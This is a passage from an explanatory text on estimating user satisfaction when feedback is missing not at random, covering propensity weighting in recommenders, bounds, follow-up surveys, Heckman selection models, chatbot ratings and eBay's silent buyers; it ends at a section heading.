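Schnabel and colleagues first showed that ignoring propensities can make the worse of two recommenders look better. They took a set of film ratings, filled in the missing ones by computer so that they knew every rating, and compared two sets of faulty predictions. One set wrongly predicted five stars for some films that users would rate one star, and the other made the same prediction for an equal number of four-star films. Across all the ratings, the average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. They then revealed only 5% of the ratings, with high ratings much more likely to appear.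 On that sample, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which reversed the order because the one-star films hardly ever appeared. Weighting restored the correct figures.

In practice analysts often have to estimate the propensities. For the LaunchCast data, Schnabel and colleagues used Bayes' rule:

P(recorded | r stars) = P(r stars | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(r stars).

The log supplies the two terms in the numerator. The denominator is the share of all songs, heard or not, that listeners would give r stars. The researchers estimated it from 5% of the random-song ratings, or about 2,700. They trained on more than 300,000 voluntary ratings and tested on the remaining random-song ratings. The mean squared error was 0.989 with weighting and 1.891 without.

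In a second test, the researchers asked 290 online workers to find the coat they would most like to buy in a mock shop with 300 coats, and then to rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. They estimated the propensities from facts such as the shopper's age and the type of coat, without using random ratings. Weighting reduced the error on the random coats by 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093, compared with 48% for the songs. The datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to the random sample, but the gap fits what Marlin and colleagues found.

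In simulations, the method performed well even as Schnabel and colleagues made their propensity estimates progressively worse, and it never did worse than making no correction. However, the chance of seeing a rating in those simulations depended only on the rating itself, which is exactly the pattern their propensity model could represent, and real logs may not follow that pattern.

### Weighting when only clicks are recorded

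With star ratings, the log at least shows which entries someone observed. With clicks, an item that a person saw and rejected leaves the same blank as one they never saw, so the analyst can't pick out the observed pairs to weight. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, found a way to weight the clicks alone. They start from the formula P(click) = e × g, with neither e nor g equal to zero for any user and item. Let c be 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, let L₁ be the model's error if the user would in fact like the item, and let L₀ be its error if they wouldn't. Each pair then contributes

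(c / e) × L₁ + (1 − c / e) × L₀.

Suppose 100 people each have a 10% chance of seeing an album, and 30 of them would like it. On average, three will see it and click. Each click counts as ten likes and minus nine dislikes, and each of the 97 people who don't click counts as one dislike. The totals are 30 likes and 97 − 27 = 70 dislikes, which is correct, although nobody knows which of the 97 would have liked the album. The negative dislikes cancel the 27 dislikes wrongly assigned to people who would have liked the album but never saw it.

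Saito and colleagues also identified where the earlier methods fail this standard. Giving every blank the same low weight is correct only if everyone has seen every item, and then there is no reason to weight clicks and blanks differently. The exposure model gives more weight to items that many people have probably seen, so it learns less about rarely seen ones.

The new formula needs a value of e for every pair, and the log doesn't contain one. Saito and colleagues estimated it from popularity, by dividing an item's clicks by those of the most popular item and taking the square root of the result. If the service's most popular album has 1,000 clicks, this method puts album X's exposure at 32% and album Y's at 17%, when the true figures are 10% and 1%. Dividing the click rates by these estimates gives an appeal of 3.2% for X and 1.7% for Y, so X still ranks above Y. Under this method, an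 album with more clicks will always have the higher estimated average appeal, because the method treats an album that everyone saw and nobody liked as one that few people came across. Individual recommendations can still improve, because each click on an obscure item counts for more.

The recommendations did improve in a test on the LaunchCast data. Saito and colleagues counted songs rated four or five stars as liked, and tested the recommendations on the randomly assigned songs. On a measure that rewards putting liked songs near the top of a list of five, their method beat the exposure model by 20.4%. For the less popular half of the songs, it beat the best rival by 11.8%. But when each method could recommend only one of these less popular songs, the exposure model did better. Saito and colleagues suspect this is because their propensities are the same for every user, even though some people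 browse much more than others.

Popularity also distorts the tests developers use to compare recommenders. *Unbiased Offline Recommender Evaluation for Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with one user and 12 items. Of the items the user likes, the log contains 75% of the popular ones and 25% of the obscure ones. Three recommenders rank the items, and a higher score is better.

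| Recommender | Score on everything the user likes | Score on the logged clicks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.463 | 0.585 |
| B | 0.463 | 0.340 |
| C | 0.494 | 0.390 |

A developer who tests recommenders on logged clicks can choose one that ranks popular items higher over one that is better. Yang and colleagues weighted clicks using an estimate, based on each item's popularity, of how likely users were to have seen it. This reduced the evaluation error on Yahoo's music data by more than 30%.

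### Sorting the blanks into groups

A newer approach treats whether a user was exposed to an item as missing data and tries to infer it. *Counterfactual Implicit Feedback Modeling* (2025) aims to estimate P(C₁ = 1), called g above, where C₁ indicates whether a user would click an item if shown it. The method sorts user–item pairs into four groups: definitely positive, highly exposed, highly unexposed and unknown. It fills in the missing exposure with different levels of confidence, then trains a model both to score each pair separately and to rank pairs correctly.

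The method has an advantage over a single weighting formula because it puts uncertain cases in their own group. But the sorting starts from the click data, so it still requires assumptions about exposure. If the method wrongly places an obscure album in the highly exposed group, the album's missing clicks count as evidence of dislike.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the product formula to chatbots as well, treating copying an answer as the click. The user has seen the answer, so the hidden factor is whether they are inclined to copy at all. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a line of conversation, however much they enjoyed it. A copy occurs only when a user is both satisfied and inclined to copy, so the method divides each uncopied answer among the other three combinations of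 satisfaction and inclination.

For example, suppose the model estimates a 70% chance that the user is satisfied and a 20% chance that a satisfied user copies the answer. The chance of no copy is 1 − (0.7 × 0.2), or 86%, and the chance that the user is satisfied but doesn't copy is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%. The reward model is therefore trained to treat an uncopied answer as 65% likely (56/86) to have satisfied the user. If we swap the two estimates, to 20% satisfied and 70% copying, the predicted number of copies is the same, but an uncopied answer is treated as only 7% likely to have satisfied the user.

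Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but here those probabilities are in doubt. In their experiments, they took datasets with known judgments and removed feedback according to probabilities they chose. This is a reasonable way to check the mathematics, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with real people's copying habits.

### Items the system never shows

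Inverse propensity weighting fails when a propensity is zero. If the music service had a rule against recommending metal to anyone who hadn't played it before, the 80 fans would still have seen album Y, and their 28 clicks would still stand for 350 people. But the other 9,000 users would have no clicks to weight, and their weight would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined.

A careless analyst might miss the problem, because the formula adds up only the entries that exist and still gives an estimate of 350 out of 10,000, or 3.5%. Using that estimate amounts to assuming that none of the 9,000 users who were never shown metal would have clicked. If we assume nothing about them, the true figure could be anywhere from 3.5% to 93.5%. More data from the same recommender would make the estimate for the fans more precise but would barely narrow that range. A recommender that trains on the log will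 probably keep withholding metal from these users, so their responses will stay missing.

Zero propensities are common because many recommenders show each person only the ten items with the highest scores. Those ten have a propensity of 1, and everything else has a propensity of 0. Giving the unseen items a small made-up propensity doesn't help, since there are still no reactions to weight.

A model can still predict whether users who have never seen a metal album would like one, for instance from how they reacted to hard rock. The prediction may be good, but it assumes that people who like hard rock also like metal, and the log contains no data to test that assumption for these users.

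### What random display buys and what it costs

Showing some items at random avoids zero propensities. Suppose the service makes 300,000 recommendations a month and picks 2% of them at random from its catalogue of 1,000 albums. Every album then has some chance of being shown to every user, and the service knows that chance as long as it records the probability at the time.

However, the lottery gives a particular album only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being chosen for any one recommendation, and each album gets about six random displays over the month. We can learn almost nothing about an album from six reactions, but all 6,000 together provide a fair test set for comparing recommenders and a way to estimate how much the ordinary log exaggerates the appeal of the albums it contains. Both studies of the LaunchCast data pooled random ratings in this way, and a few thousand were enough because they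 were used to estimate only a few numbers that applied to all songs.

To learn about one album, the service would have to concentrate its random displays on that album. If it showed album Y to 1,000 randomly chosen users and 12.5% clicked, the margin of error would be about two percentage points either way. That is far more precise than an estimate that one person's click can change from 12.5% to 8%.

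Showing random items gives users worse recommendations. Most of the randomly chosen songs in the LaunchCast study got low ratings, as Marlin and colleagues noted in a later paper. If the music service's usual recommendations get clicks 10% of the time and random ones 2%, then 6,000 random displays lose about 480 clicks, or 1.6% of the month's total. The loss affects some users more than others. A new user who gets two baffling albums on the first day may not come back, and the log will show that they left but not why.

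A music service can probably choose some of its recommendations at random without doing much harm, but a chatbot that answers medical questions can't safely choose its answers that way. Its developers could randomise among answers that have already passed a safety check, just as the music service could draw from each user's top 50 albums instead of the whole catalogue. This lowers the risk of a bad choice, but developers also learn less about users' preferences, because everything outside the permitted set still has a propensity (the probability of being shown) of zero.

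Random display ensures that an item was on the screen, but not that the user noticed it. If half the users never look at the part of the page where album Y appears, a click rate of 12.5% means that 25% of the people who noticed it clicked. Economists study this gap as limited attention. A service that always puts its recommendations in that spot can use the 12.5% to predict clicks, but using it to estimate how many people like the look of the album would give half the true number.

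## Estimating what silent users thought

All 10,000 of the assistant's users saw an answer, but 9,100 gave no feedback on it. Some methods for estimating what these silent users thought assume almost nothing and give a wide range of possible figures. Others give a single figure but rely on assumptions that may be false.

### Bounds

Overall satisfaction is a weighted average of satisfaction among raters and satisfaction among silent users:

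P(satisfied) = 0.09 × P(satisfied | rated) + 0.91 × P(satisfied | silent).

The log gives every term except the last, which must lie between 0 and 1. Setting that term to 0 and then to 1 gives the bounds, 7.2% and 98.2%, which are the two extremes seen earlier. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach from the late 1980s as an alternative to adding assumptions until the data yield one number.

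The bounds are 91 percentage points apart because 91% of users are silent. They would be just as far apart with ten million users and the same response rate.

An analyst can narrow the range with modest assumptions. Suppose the developer assumes, based on similar rating buttons, that at most 30% of either satisfied or dissatisfied users leave a rating. Then the 720 thumbs-up and 180 thumbs-down imply at least 2,400 satisfied users and 600 dissatisfied ones, which puts satisfaction between 24% and 94%. Alternatively, the developer might assume that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate as satisfied ones, which puts satisfaction at 80% or more. The opposite assumption puts it at 80% or less, so if the developer gets the direction wrong, the estimated range will exclude the true value.

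Bounds also need a scale with a top and a bottom. If the 9% who rated had given an average of 4.2 stars out of five, the average for all users would be between 1.3 and 4.9. If they had reported how many minutes the assistant saved them, the average would have no upper bound, because a silent user might have saved any amount of time.

### Asking a random sample of silent users

The most direct way to find out what silent users thought is to ask some of them. Suppose the developer picks 400 of the 9,100 at random and asks whether they were satisfied with the answer. Of the 300 who reply, 174, or 58%, say yes. If the other 100 have similar opinions, overall satisfaction is

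(720 + 0.58 × 9,100) / 10,000 = 60%.

The follow-up therefore points to the case described earlier in which 12% of satisfied users and 4.5% of dissatisfied ones left a rating.

But the 100 people who ignored the follow-up may have different opinions. If all of them were dissatisfied, only 174 of the 400 were satisfied, and the overall figure is 46.8%. If all of them were satisfied, it is 69.5%. The follow-up narrowed the gap between the bounds from 91 percentage points to 23 without any assumption about people who don't reply.

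We also have to allow for sampling error, since a different sample of 400 would have given slightly different answers. The margin of error on the 60% is about five points either way (1.96 × 0.91 × √(0.58 × 0.42 / 300)). Adding a similar margin to each bound widens the range to about 42% to 74%.

Sending more invitations reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty about people who don't reply. If the developer asked 1,600 people and 75% still replied, the bounds would remain 23 points apart. If 360 of the original 400 replied, the bounds would be only 9 points apart. If the developer used a pop-up that only 60 of the 400 answered, they would be 77 points apart. It therefore makes sense to spend money on reminders or a small payment before enlarging the sample.

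Reminders can also provide information about the people who never reply. Suppose the 300 replies came in two rounds:

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Replied to the first message | 123 | 80 |
| Replied to the reminder | 51 | 46 |

This estimate assumes that a satisfied user is equally likely to answer either message. The second round brought 41% as many satisfied replies as the first, so 41% of satisfied users must have remained after the first round, and the chance of answering is 59%. That implies about 210 satisfied users in the sample, of whom 36 never replied. The same calculation gives 188 dissatisfied users, of whom 62 never replied. The estimated total of 98 silent users is close to the actual 100. Under this assumption, overall satisfaction is about 53%.

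The weak point is the assumption that the chance of answering stays the same. Some people never answer messages of this kind, and the two rounds of replies contain no information about them. Survey researchers have developed several corrections based on repeated contact. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) produces estimates for a whole population from respondents' data alone, and *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) uses contact attempts to correct a survey of voter turnout.

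### Choosing whom to ask

The 400 people need to be a random sample of the silent users, or at least a sample in which the developer knows everyone's chance of selection. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) relies on this kind of control over selection. In its setting, a developer with a limited budget for human judgments of AI outputs chooses which outputs people will judge, based on what is already known about those outputs, including predictions from AI models. The missing judgments are then missing at random (MAR) by design. When following up with silent users, the developer has the same control over who gets the question but not over who answers it.

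Designers may be inclined to send questions to the people who usually reply. *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests* (Robinson, Tax and colleagues, 2023) explored what happens when a system takes the chance of a reply into account. In active learning, a model picks the examples whose labels would teach it the most. The study simulated 50 rounds of ten requests each, with an overall response rate of about 30%. When non-response was completely random, the models learned more slowly but kept improving. When it was concentrated in one region of the data, where only one request in a thousand got an answer, they stopped improving or got worse. A model tends to be least certain where it has the fewest labels, so it can waste many requests on examples that nobody will label.

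Robinson and colleagues' remedy was to multiply the value of each label by an optimistic estimate of the chance of getting it. This generally helped in three of their four artificial datasets. In the fourth it made things worse, because the model learned a rule that worked for cases likely to get a response but failed on the rest. They also tested the method on records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, where a system can learn whether a click leads to a purchase only if the shopper clicks. The correction improved a standard measure of accuracy by up to 10%, but the gains were smaller when the predictions of who would click were less accurate.

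These experiments covered non-response that is completely random or depends on recorded characteristics. Robinson and colleagues set aside non-response that depends on something unrecorded, which is the main worry with satisfaction ratings. Their fourth dataset still shows a risk for anyone planning a follow-up, because favouring people who reply brings in more answers but may leave out the people whose opinions are missing.

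An AI judge can help a developer learn more from a small sample. Suppose a judge model assesses the answers that all 9,100 silent users received and rates 70% as satisfactory. Among the 300 answers with a follow-up reply, it rates 68% as satisfactory, while the users themselves were satisfied with 58%. The judge overestimates satisfaction by 10 points, so the corrected figure for silent users is 60%. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar correction in training. It starts from a large set of AI-made preference labels and subtracts the bias measured on a smaller set labelled by humans. The method doesn't model people who decline to give a label, so it can't correct the bias in a follow-up that only contented users answered.

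### Varying the assumption

A developer who can't contact silent users can still work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. This is a sensitivity analysis. Let k be the number of times likelier a satisfied user is to leave a rating than a dissatisfied one. There were four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, so among all users there are 4/k satisfied people for every dissatisfied one. The satisfied share is therefore

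4 / (4 + k).

| k (how many times likelier satisfied users are to rate) | Satisfied share of all users |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 1.33 | 75% |
| 2.67 | 60% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 20% |

The conclusion that most users are satisfied holds unless satisfied users are at least four times as likely to rate as dissatisfied users. If the developer has promised a satisfaction rate of 75%, satisfied users need only be 1.33 times as likely to rate for the true rate to fall short. Reporting these thresholds lets readers apply their own views about who uses the buttons.

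Numbers from other services are a poor guide to k. In the LaunchCast study, a five-star opinion of a song was about 16 times as likely to be recorded as a one-star opinion. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that dissatisfied chatbot users are typically 2.5 times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, which makes k 0.4. Applying these two ratios to the assistant gives satisfaction estimates of 20% and 91%, respectively. The comparison is rough, since the LaunchCast ratio partly reflects which songs people heard, but it shows why a developer should measure k on the same buttons and the same kind of user.

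A pattern-mixture model handles the same uncertainty in a different way. It splits people by their pattern of response, here into raters and silent users, and describes the opinions of each group separately. The analyst then has to state how the groups differ. If silent users' satisfaction is d percentage points lower than raters', the overall figure is

80% − 0.91 × d.

Overall satisfaction falls to 50% when d is 33 points. The follow-up found that 58% of silent users were satisfied, so d is 22 points and overall satisfaction is 60%, as before.

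A pattern-mixture model makes an assumption about what silent users think, whereas k describes how users' opinions affect whether they rate. The choice between them depends partly on which one people can discuss sensibly. A support manager may have a good idea of whether quiet customers are less happy than vocal ones but no idea how many times more likely a happy customer is to press a button. The analyst can also vary the gap d by subject, for instance by allowing a larger one for medical questions than for recipes.

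*On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (2023) describes a general class of models in which the analyst fixes one number in advance, the strength of the link between responding and the outcome after adjusting for all recorded characteristics. Setting that number to zero means assuming the data are missing at random (MAR), and the analyst can then vary it to see what changes.

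### Heckman's correction

A selection model tries to estimate the link between opinion and response from the data. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known example in the 1970s to deal with a problem in wage data. Economists observe wages only for people who have jobs, and those people may differ from everyone else in the wages they could earn. Silent users pose the same problem, with satisfaction in place of wages and leaving a rating in place of having a job.

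Suppose each user has a level of satisfaction S, with an unknown average μ and a standard deviation of 1. Each user also has a willingness to rate V, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and leaves a rating if V is above some threshold c. We assume that S and V jointly follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with correlation ρ. Among users with a given willingness V, average satisfaction is then

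μ + ρV.

To get the average among raters, we need the average willingness of people above the threshold. For a bell curve, this is

λ = (height of the curve at c) / (share of people above c).

Economists call λ the inverse Mills ratio. The average satisfaction of raters is therefore

μ + ρλ.

The term ρλ is the error from treating raters as typical. With a correlation of 0.3, its size depends on the response rate:

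| Response rate | Threshold c | Height of curve at c | λ | Error (0.3 × λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.176 | 1.755 | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.348 | 1.159 | 0.35 |

The error is smaller at 30% because the raters now include people who are less eager to give their opinion.

The analyst first uses recorded characteristics to estimate each person's chance of responding and converts it to a value of λ, then fits a regression to the observed ratings with λ as an extra explanatory variable. The coefficient on λ estimates ρ times the standard deviation of satisfaction. For thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a related model treats a thumbs-up as satisfaction above a certain level.

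A single response rate isn't enough to find μ, the average satisfaction of all users, because we have one equation and two unknowns, μ and the correlation between satisfaction and the tendency to respond. Suppose 10% of users respond and their average satisfaction is 0.73. Then μ could be 0.73 if the correlation is zero, 0.20 if it is 0.3, or −0.32 if it is 0.6.

Recorded characteristics don't necessarily help. People who have long conversations with the assistant may rate more often, which gives them a different λ, but they may also be happier with it. Without other information, the model can separate these two effects only through the slight curve in the relationship between λ and the characteristics that predict response. That relationship is nearly a straight line over much of its range, so the answer depends heavily on the bell-curve assumption.

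The analyst needs an instrument, which is statisticians' term for something that changes whether people respond but has no effect on their opinion. *On Doubly Robust Estimation* gives an example from a household survey of HIV in Mochudi, Botswana. Experienced interviewers probably persuade more people to take part, but among comparable households, an interviewer's experience is unrelated to whether somebody has HIV. The households must be comparable because a survey organiser might send the best interviewers to the most difficult areas.

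### Randomly varying the request

A developer can create an instrument by randomly varying how the system asks for ratings. Suppose a random half of users see small thumbs icons below the answer and 10% of them respond, while the other half get a pop-up question and 30% respond. Random assignment means the two halves start with the same average opinion, so any difference between their ratings should come from who responds.

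If average satisfaction is 0.73 among raters who saw the icons and 0.55 among those who got the pop-up, we have two equations:

0.73 = μ + 1.755ρ

0.55 = μ + 1.159ρ

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.18 = 0.596ρ, so ρ is about 0.3. Putting that back into either equation gives μ ≈ 0.20.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. With 5,000 users in each half, there would be 500 raters in one group and 1,500 in the other, and the margin of error on μ would be about ±0.22. The raters' average scores would have margins of error below ±0.1, but they would leave out the users who didn't rate.

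The request also has to change the response rate substantially. If the pop-up raised it only from 10% to 12%, a correlation of 0.3 would produce a gap of 0.03 between the groups, too small to distinguish from noise. For example, the survey analyzed in *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* had randomly varied an advance postcard, the length of the title, the position of the political questions and whether a prepaid incentive was visible. Together these features had no clear effect on who responded (p = 0.418), so the paper used contact attempts instead.

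A randomised request for ratings is useful even without assuming a bell curve. Suppose the developer shows a pop-up to a second random group of 10,000 users and gets 2,200 thumbs-up and 800 thumbs-down. Approval among raters is 73%, compared with 80% in the original group, which suggests that people who need prompting are less satisfied. The second group gave 1,480 more thumbs-up and 620 more thumbs-down than the first. If the pop-up didn't put off anyone who would have rated anyway, about 70% of the people who rate only when prompted are satisfied. The other 7,000 users still haven't rated, so overall satisfaction could be anywhere from 22% to 92%.

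### How the selection model breaks

The correction from two response rates depends on the assumed shape of the curve. In the example, the most willing 10% of users had an average satisfaction of 0.73. Adding the next 20% lowered the average to 0.55, so those users must have averaged 0.46. The remaining 70% never rated anything, so their estimated average of 0.05 comes from assuming a bell curve.

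Other patterns of opinion fit the same ratings. The most willing 10% might be unusually enthusiastic, with everyone else averaging 0.46, which would make the true overall average 0.49. Or the remaining 70% might average −0.5 because many of them gave up in disgust, which would make the overall average −0.19. Both cases would produce the same two averages among raters, so the model's estimate would be 0.20 each time.

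A related problem arises when people with strong opinions are the most likely to rate. LaunchCast listeners, for example, said they were most likely to rate songs they loved or hated. A model with one correlation between satisfaction and willingness to rate assumes that average satisfaction rises or falls steadily with willingness, so it can't represent cases where the most and least satisfied people are both the most willing to rate.

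The method also fails if the request changes people's opinions. Suppose the pop-up irritates users and lowers their satisfaction by 0.1. The average among prompted raters falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and the model attributes the whole gap of 0.28 to selection. It estimates a correlation of 0.47 and a true average of about −0.09 instead of 0.20. This error is almost three times the drop in satisfaction that caused it. A friendly message that improves people's mood would cause an error in the other direction.

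Developers can reduce this risk by varying the request only after the user has finished reading, and by keeping the question's wording the same. They can also check whether the two groups differ in things the system records for everyone, such as how often users return. A difference would suggest that the request changed more than the response rate.

### Selection models for chatbot feedback

Morandi and Viswanathan built a selection model for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbots. To test it, they took 20,000 AI-written answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer. They counted answers scoring at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true satisfaction rate 62%. Then they simulated users whose response rates varied by topic, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

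| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings | 26% | none given |
| Weighting by each topic's response rate | 38% | none given |
| Selection model with the same two response rates for every topic | 85% | 83% to 86% |
| Selection model with rates that vary by topic and weak assumptions about them | 30% | 14% to 53% |
| The same model with stronger assumptions about response rates | 55% | 38% to 72% |

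Weighting by topic helped a little because it corrected for some topics attracting more feedback than others, but it couldn't correct for dissatisfied users responding more often within a topic. The last model did better because it started by assuming that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to do so. It allowed both figures to vary and assumed little about satisfaction itself.

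The test was rather favourable to this model. The simulation drew satisfied users' response rates evenly from between 2% and 12%, so their average matched the 7% the model assumed. When Morandi and Viswanathan ran a version in which satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the model's estimate was off by 12.5 points, while the plain average of the ratings was off by only 2.5.

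Its uncertainty intervals were more reassuring. In 50 runs of the main simulation, all the intervals contained the true value, though they were typically about 40 points wide. A simpler model, which assumed that satisfied and dissatisfied users within each topic were equally likely to respond, produced intervals only about 6 points wide, and none of the 50 contained the true value. In the main test, the two models predicted the observed ratings about equally well, so a developer couldn't have used the accuracy of those predictions to choose between them.

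Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators set the assumed response rates from their own dashboards, using a rough guess that half of users are satisfied. This is risky because the calculation then returns the initial guess. If 720 of 10,000 users give a thumbs-up and 180 give a thumbs-down, the guess implies that 14.4% of satisfied users and 3.6% of dissatisfied users respond. Putting those rates back into the calculation gives satisfaction of 50%. The researchers argue that the procedure isn't circular because the model allows a wide range around each rate, but the centre of each range still comes from the guess. The follow-up of 400 users gives rates of 12% and 4.5% without a guess about overall satisfaction.

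Wang and colleagues' method for copied answers is also a selection model, since it estimates both whether a user likes an answer and whether the user is inclined to copy it. With simulated copying on UltraFeedback, its predictions explained 52% of the variation in the true judgments, compared with 15% for a model that counted every uncopied answer as bad. The gap shrank as copying became more common, to about 10 points when 90% of satisfied users copied.

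The method uses the same text to estimate whether users like an answer and whether they copy it. It has no instrument, meaning a variable that affects one without affecting the other. A developer could create one by giving a random subset of users a larger copy button, which would probably change how often they copy answers but not what they think of them.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mostly on what the developer is still able to do.

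| Situation | Method to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has only an old log | Bounds and a sensitivity analysis | Whether the decision changes within the plausible range of k |
| The developer can contact silent users | A random follow-up with reminders | How many people reply, and the bounds for those who don't |
| Users are anonymous, but the developer can change the interface | A randomised rating request | Whether it changes the response rate without affecting opinions |
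| The developer needs a single figure from a randomised request | A selection model | Whether the figure changes when the bell-curve assumption does |
| The developer has a trusted follow-up and many unrated answers | An AI judge corrected with the follow-up replies | Whether the judge's errors are similar among people who didn't reply |

Bounds are worth calculating first in every case because they take a minute and show how much of the final answer will depend on assumptions. If the developer can contact silent users, a follow-up is usually the best next step. It measures opinions directly instead of inferring them as the other methods do, and the developer can use the response rates it reveals in a sensitivity analysis of later logs from the same buttons.

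How much more work the estimate needs depends on the decision. If the developer will withdraw the assistant only if satisfaction is below 40%, the follow-up is enough, because the lower bound is about 42% even after subtracting the margin of error. If the threshold is 55%, the follow-up doesn't settle the decision. Getting replies from some of the 100 people who answered neither the first message nor the reminder would then be more useful than fitting a more elaborate model to the 300 existing replies.

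## What eBay learned from buyers who left no feedback

Two pairs of researchers used missing feedback from eBay buyers as evidence of how well sales had gone, without contacting the buyers. The second pair also tested their interpretation by changing the search results that more than a million shoppers saw.

After a sale, an eBay buyer can leave the seller positive, neutral or negative feedback, or none. Until 2008, sellers could rate buyers in the same way. *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) examined 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers left feedback on 68% of them, and 99% of that feedback was positive. Dellarocas and Wood doubted that buyers were so satisfied, partly because online auctions made up 16% of the consumer fraud complaints that the US Federal Trade Commission received in 2004. If all the feedback was honest, the share of satisfied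 buyers could have been anywhere from 67% (if every silent buyer was dissatisfied) to 99.3% (if every one was satisfied).

### Two reports on the same sale

Dellarocas and Wood treated silence as a fourth type of message, alongside eBay's three types of feedback. With four possible messages from the buyer and four from the seller, each sale falls into one of 16 combinations. How often each combination occurs depends on both what people experienced and how willing they were to report it, and the method separates these two effects.

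A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose buyers have only good or bad experiences.

| Seller's message | Sales | Buyer praised | Buyer complained | Buyer silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1,000 | 720 | 20 | 260 |
| Complaint | 100 | 32 | 12 | 56 |

Let each buyer who praised stand for x satisfied buyers, and each buyer who complained stand for y dissatisfied ones. Every buyer was one or the other, so

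720x + 20y = 1,000

32x + 12y = 100.

The solution, x = 1.25 and y = 5, means that satisfied buyers leave feedback 80% of the time and dissatisfied buyers 20% of the time. About 15% of these buyers were dissatisfied, but only 4% of the feedback was negative.

This selection model uses the seller's report in place of a randomised request for ratings. It assumes, among other things, that buyers either report their experience honestly or say nothing, and that each type of experience has its own type of feedback. Dellarocas and Wood argue that traders have little to gain by lying because most never deal with each other again. They also prove that without these assumptions, even unlimited data would not determine how many buyers were satisfied.

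The buyer's decision to post must also depend only on the buyer's own experience. Finally, the two traders' experiences must be related. If buyers were just as happy with the sales that sellers complained about as with other sales, the second equation would be a scaled-down copy of the first and would add no information.

On eBay, each trader saw the other's feedback as soon as it appeared, so a buyer's decision to post could depend on the seller's message. Dellarocas and Wood built a fuller model in which the first message could change the second trader's chance of posting. Recording who posted first raised the number of possible feedback patterns from 16 to 25, but that was still too few to estimate the model's 33 unknowns, so they also used the number of days each trader took to post. Praise tends to come sooner than complaints because disputes take time.

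| Buyer's experience | Estimated share of buyers | Chance of leaving feedback if the seller hasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

The last figure is imprecise, with a range of 52% to 97%, but the mildly dissatisfied buyers stand out because they almost never left feedback. If the seller had already praised them, they posted at about a third of their previous rate, while satisfied buyers posted at more than three times theirs. Very dissatisfied buyers also became more likely to post after praise, which Dellarocas and Wood attribute to the seller having already used the only chance to retaliate.

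These estimates imply that about 63% of the silent buyers were dissatisfied and the other 37% had no complaint, so silence was not a reliable sign of a bad experience in any single sale.

The 20.4% estimate also depends heavily on the model. It represents about 10,400 mildly dissatisfied buyers, of whom only around 160 left neutral feedback, so each neutral comment represents roughly 65 people. The reported margin of error is less than one percentage point, but it doesn't account for errors in the model's assumptions. For example, some disappointed buyers may have left positive feedback out of politeness.

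Buyers and sellers may also have stayed silent for a shared reason unrelated to satisfaction. Neither side left feedback in 11.8% of sales, compared with the 7% expected if they had decided independently. In the model, the excess comes from shared bad experiences and traders' reactions to each other's feedback. But regular trading partners who no longer bothered to rate each other would produce the same pattern.

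### Counting silence against the seller

*The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) presents direct evidence that buyers kept quiet about bad experiences. Of more than 44 million sales on eBay's US site in October 2011, 0.39% received negative feedback, yet buyers opened disputes over more than 1%. Opening a dispute takes much more effort than leaving negative feedback, so effort alone can't explain the difference.

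eBay's usual score, percent positive, divides a seller's positive feedback by all the feedback the seller received. Nosko and Tadelis divided it by all the seller's sales instead, and called the result effective percent positive, or EPP. They illustrate it with two sellers:

| Seller | Sales | Positive | Negative | Silent | Percent positive | EPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 99 | 1 | 20 | 99% | 82.5% |
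| B | 150 | 99 | 1 | 50 | 99% | 66% |

The median seller in their data had a percent positive score of 100% and an EPP of 67%. EPP varied widely among sellers, while percent positive hardly varied.

An EPP of 66% doesn't mean that a third of B's buyers were unhappy. If feedback is honest,

EPP = share of buyers satisfied × chance that a satisfied buyer leaves feedback.

In the 2002 coin auctions, buyers left positive feedback on 67% of sales, while the model estimated that they were satisfied with 79%. EPP can still rank sellers correctly if each seller's satisfied buyers are about equally likely to leave feedback.

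To check whether EPP reflected buyers' experiences, Nosko and Tadelis followed 935,326 people who joined eBay in 2011. Buyers were about four percentage points more likely to buy from eBay again within 180 days if their seller was in the top quarter for EPP rather than the bottom quarter. eBay didn't display sellers' total sales, so buyers couldn't have calculated EPP and chosen sellers by it. They might still have responded to something else that high-EPP sellers had in common, so an experiment was useful.

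### Testing the measure in search results

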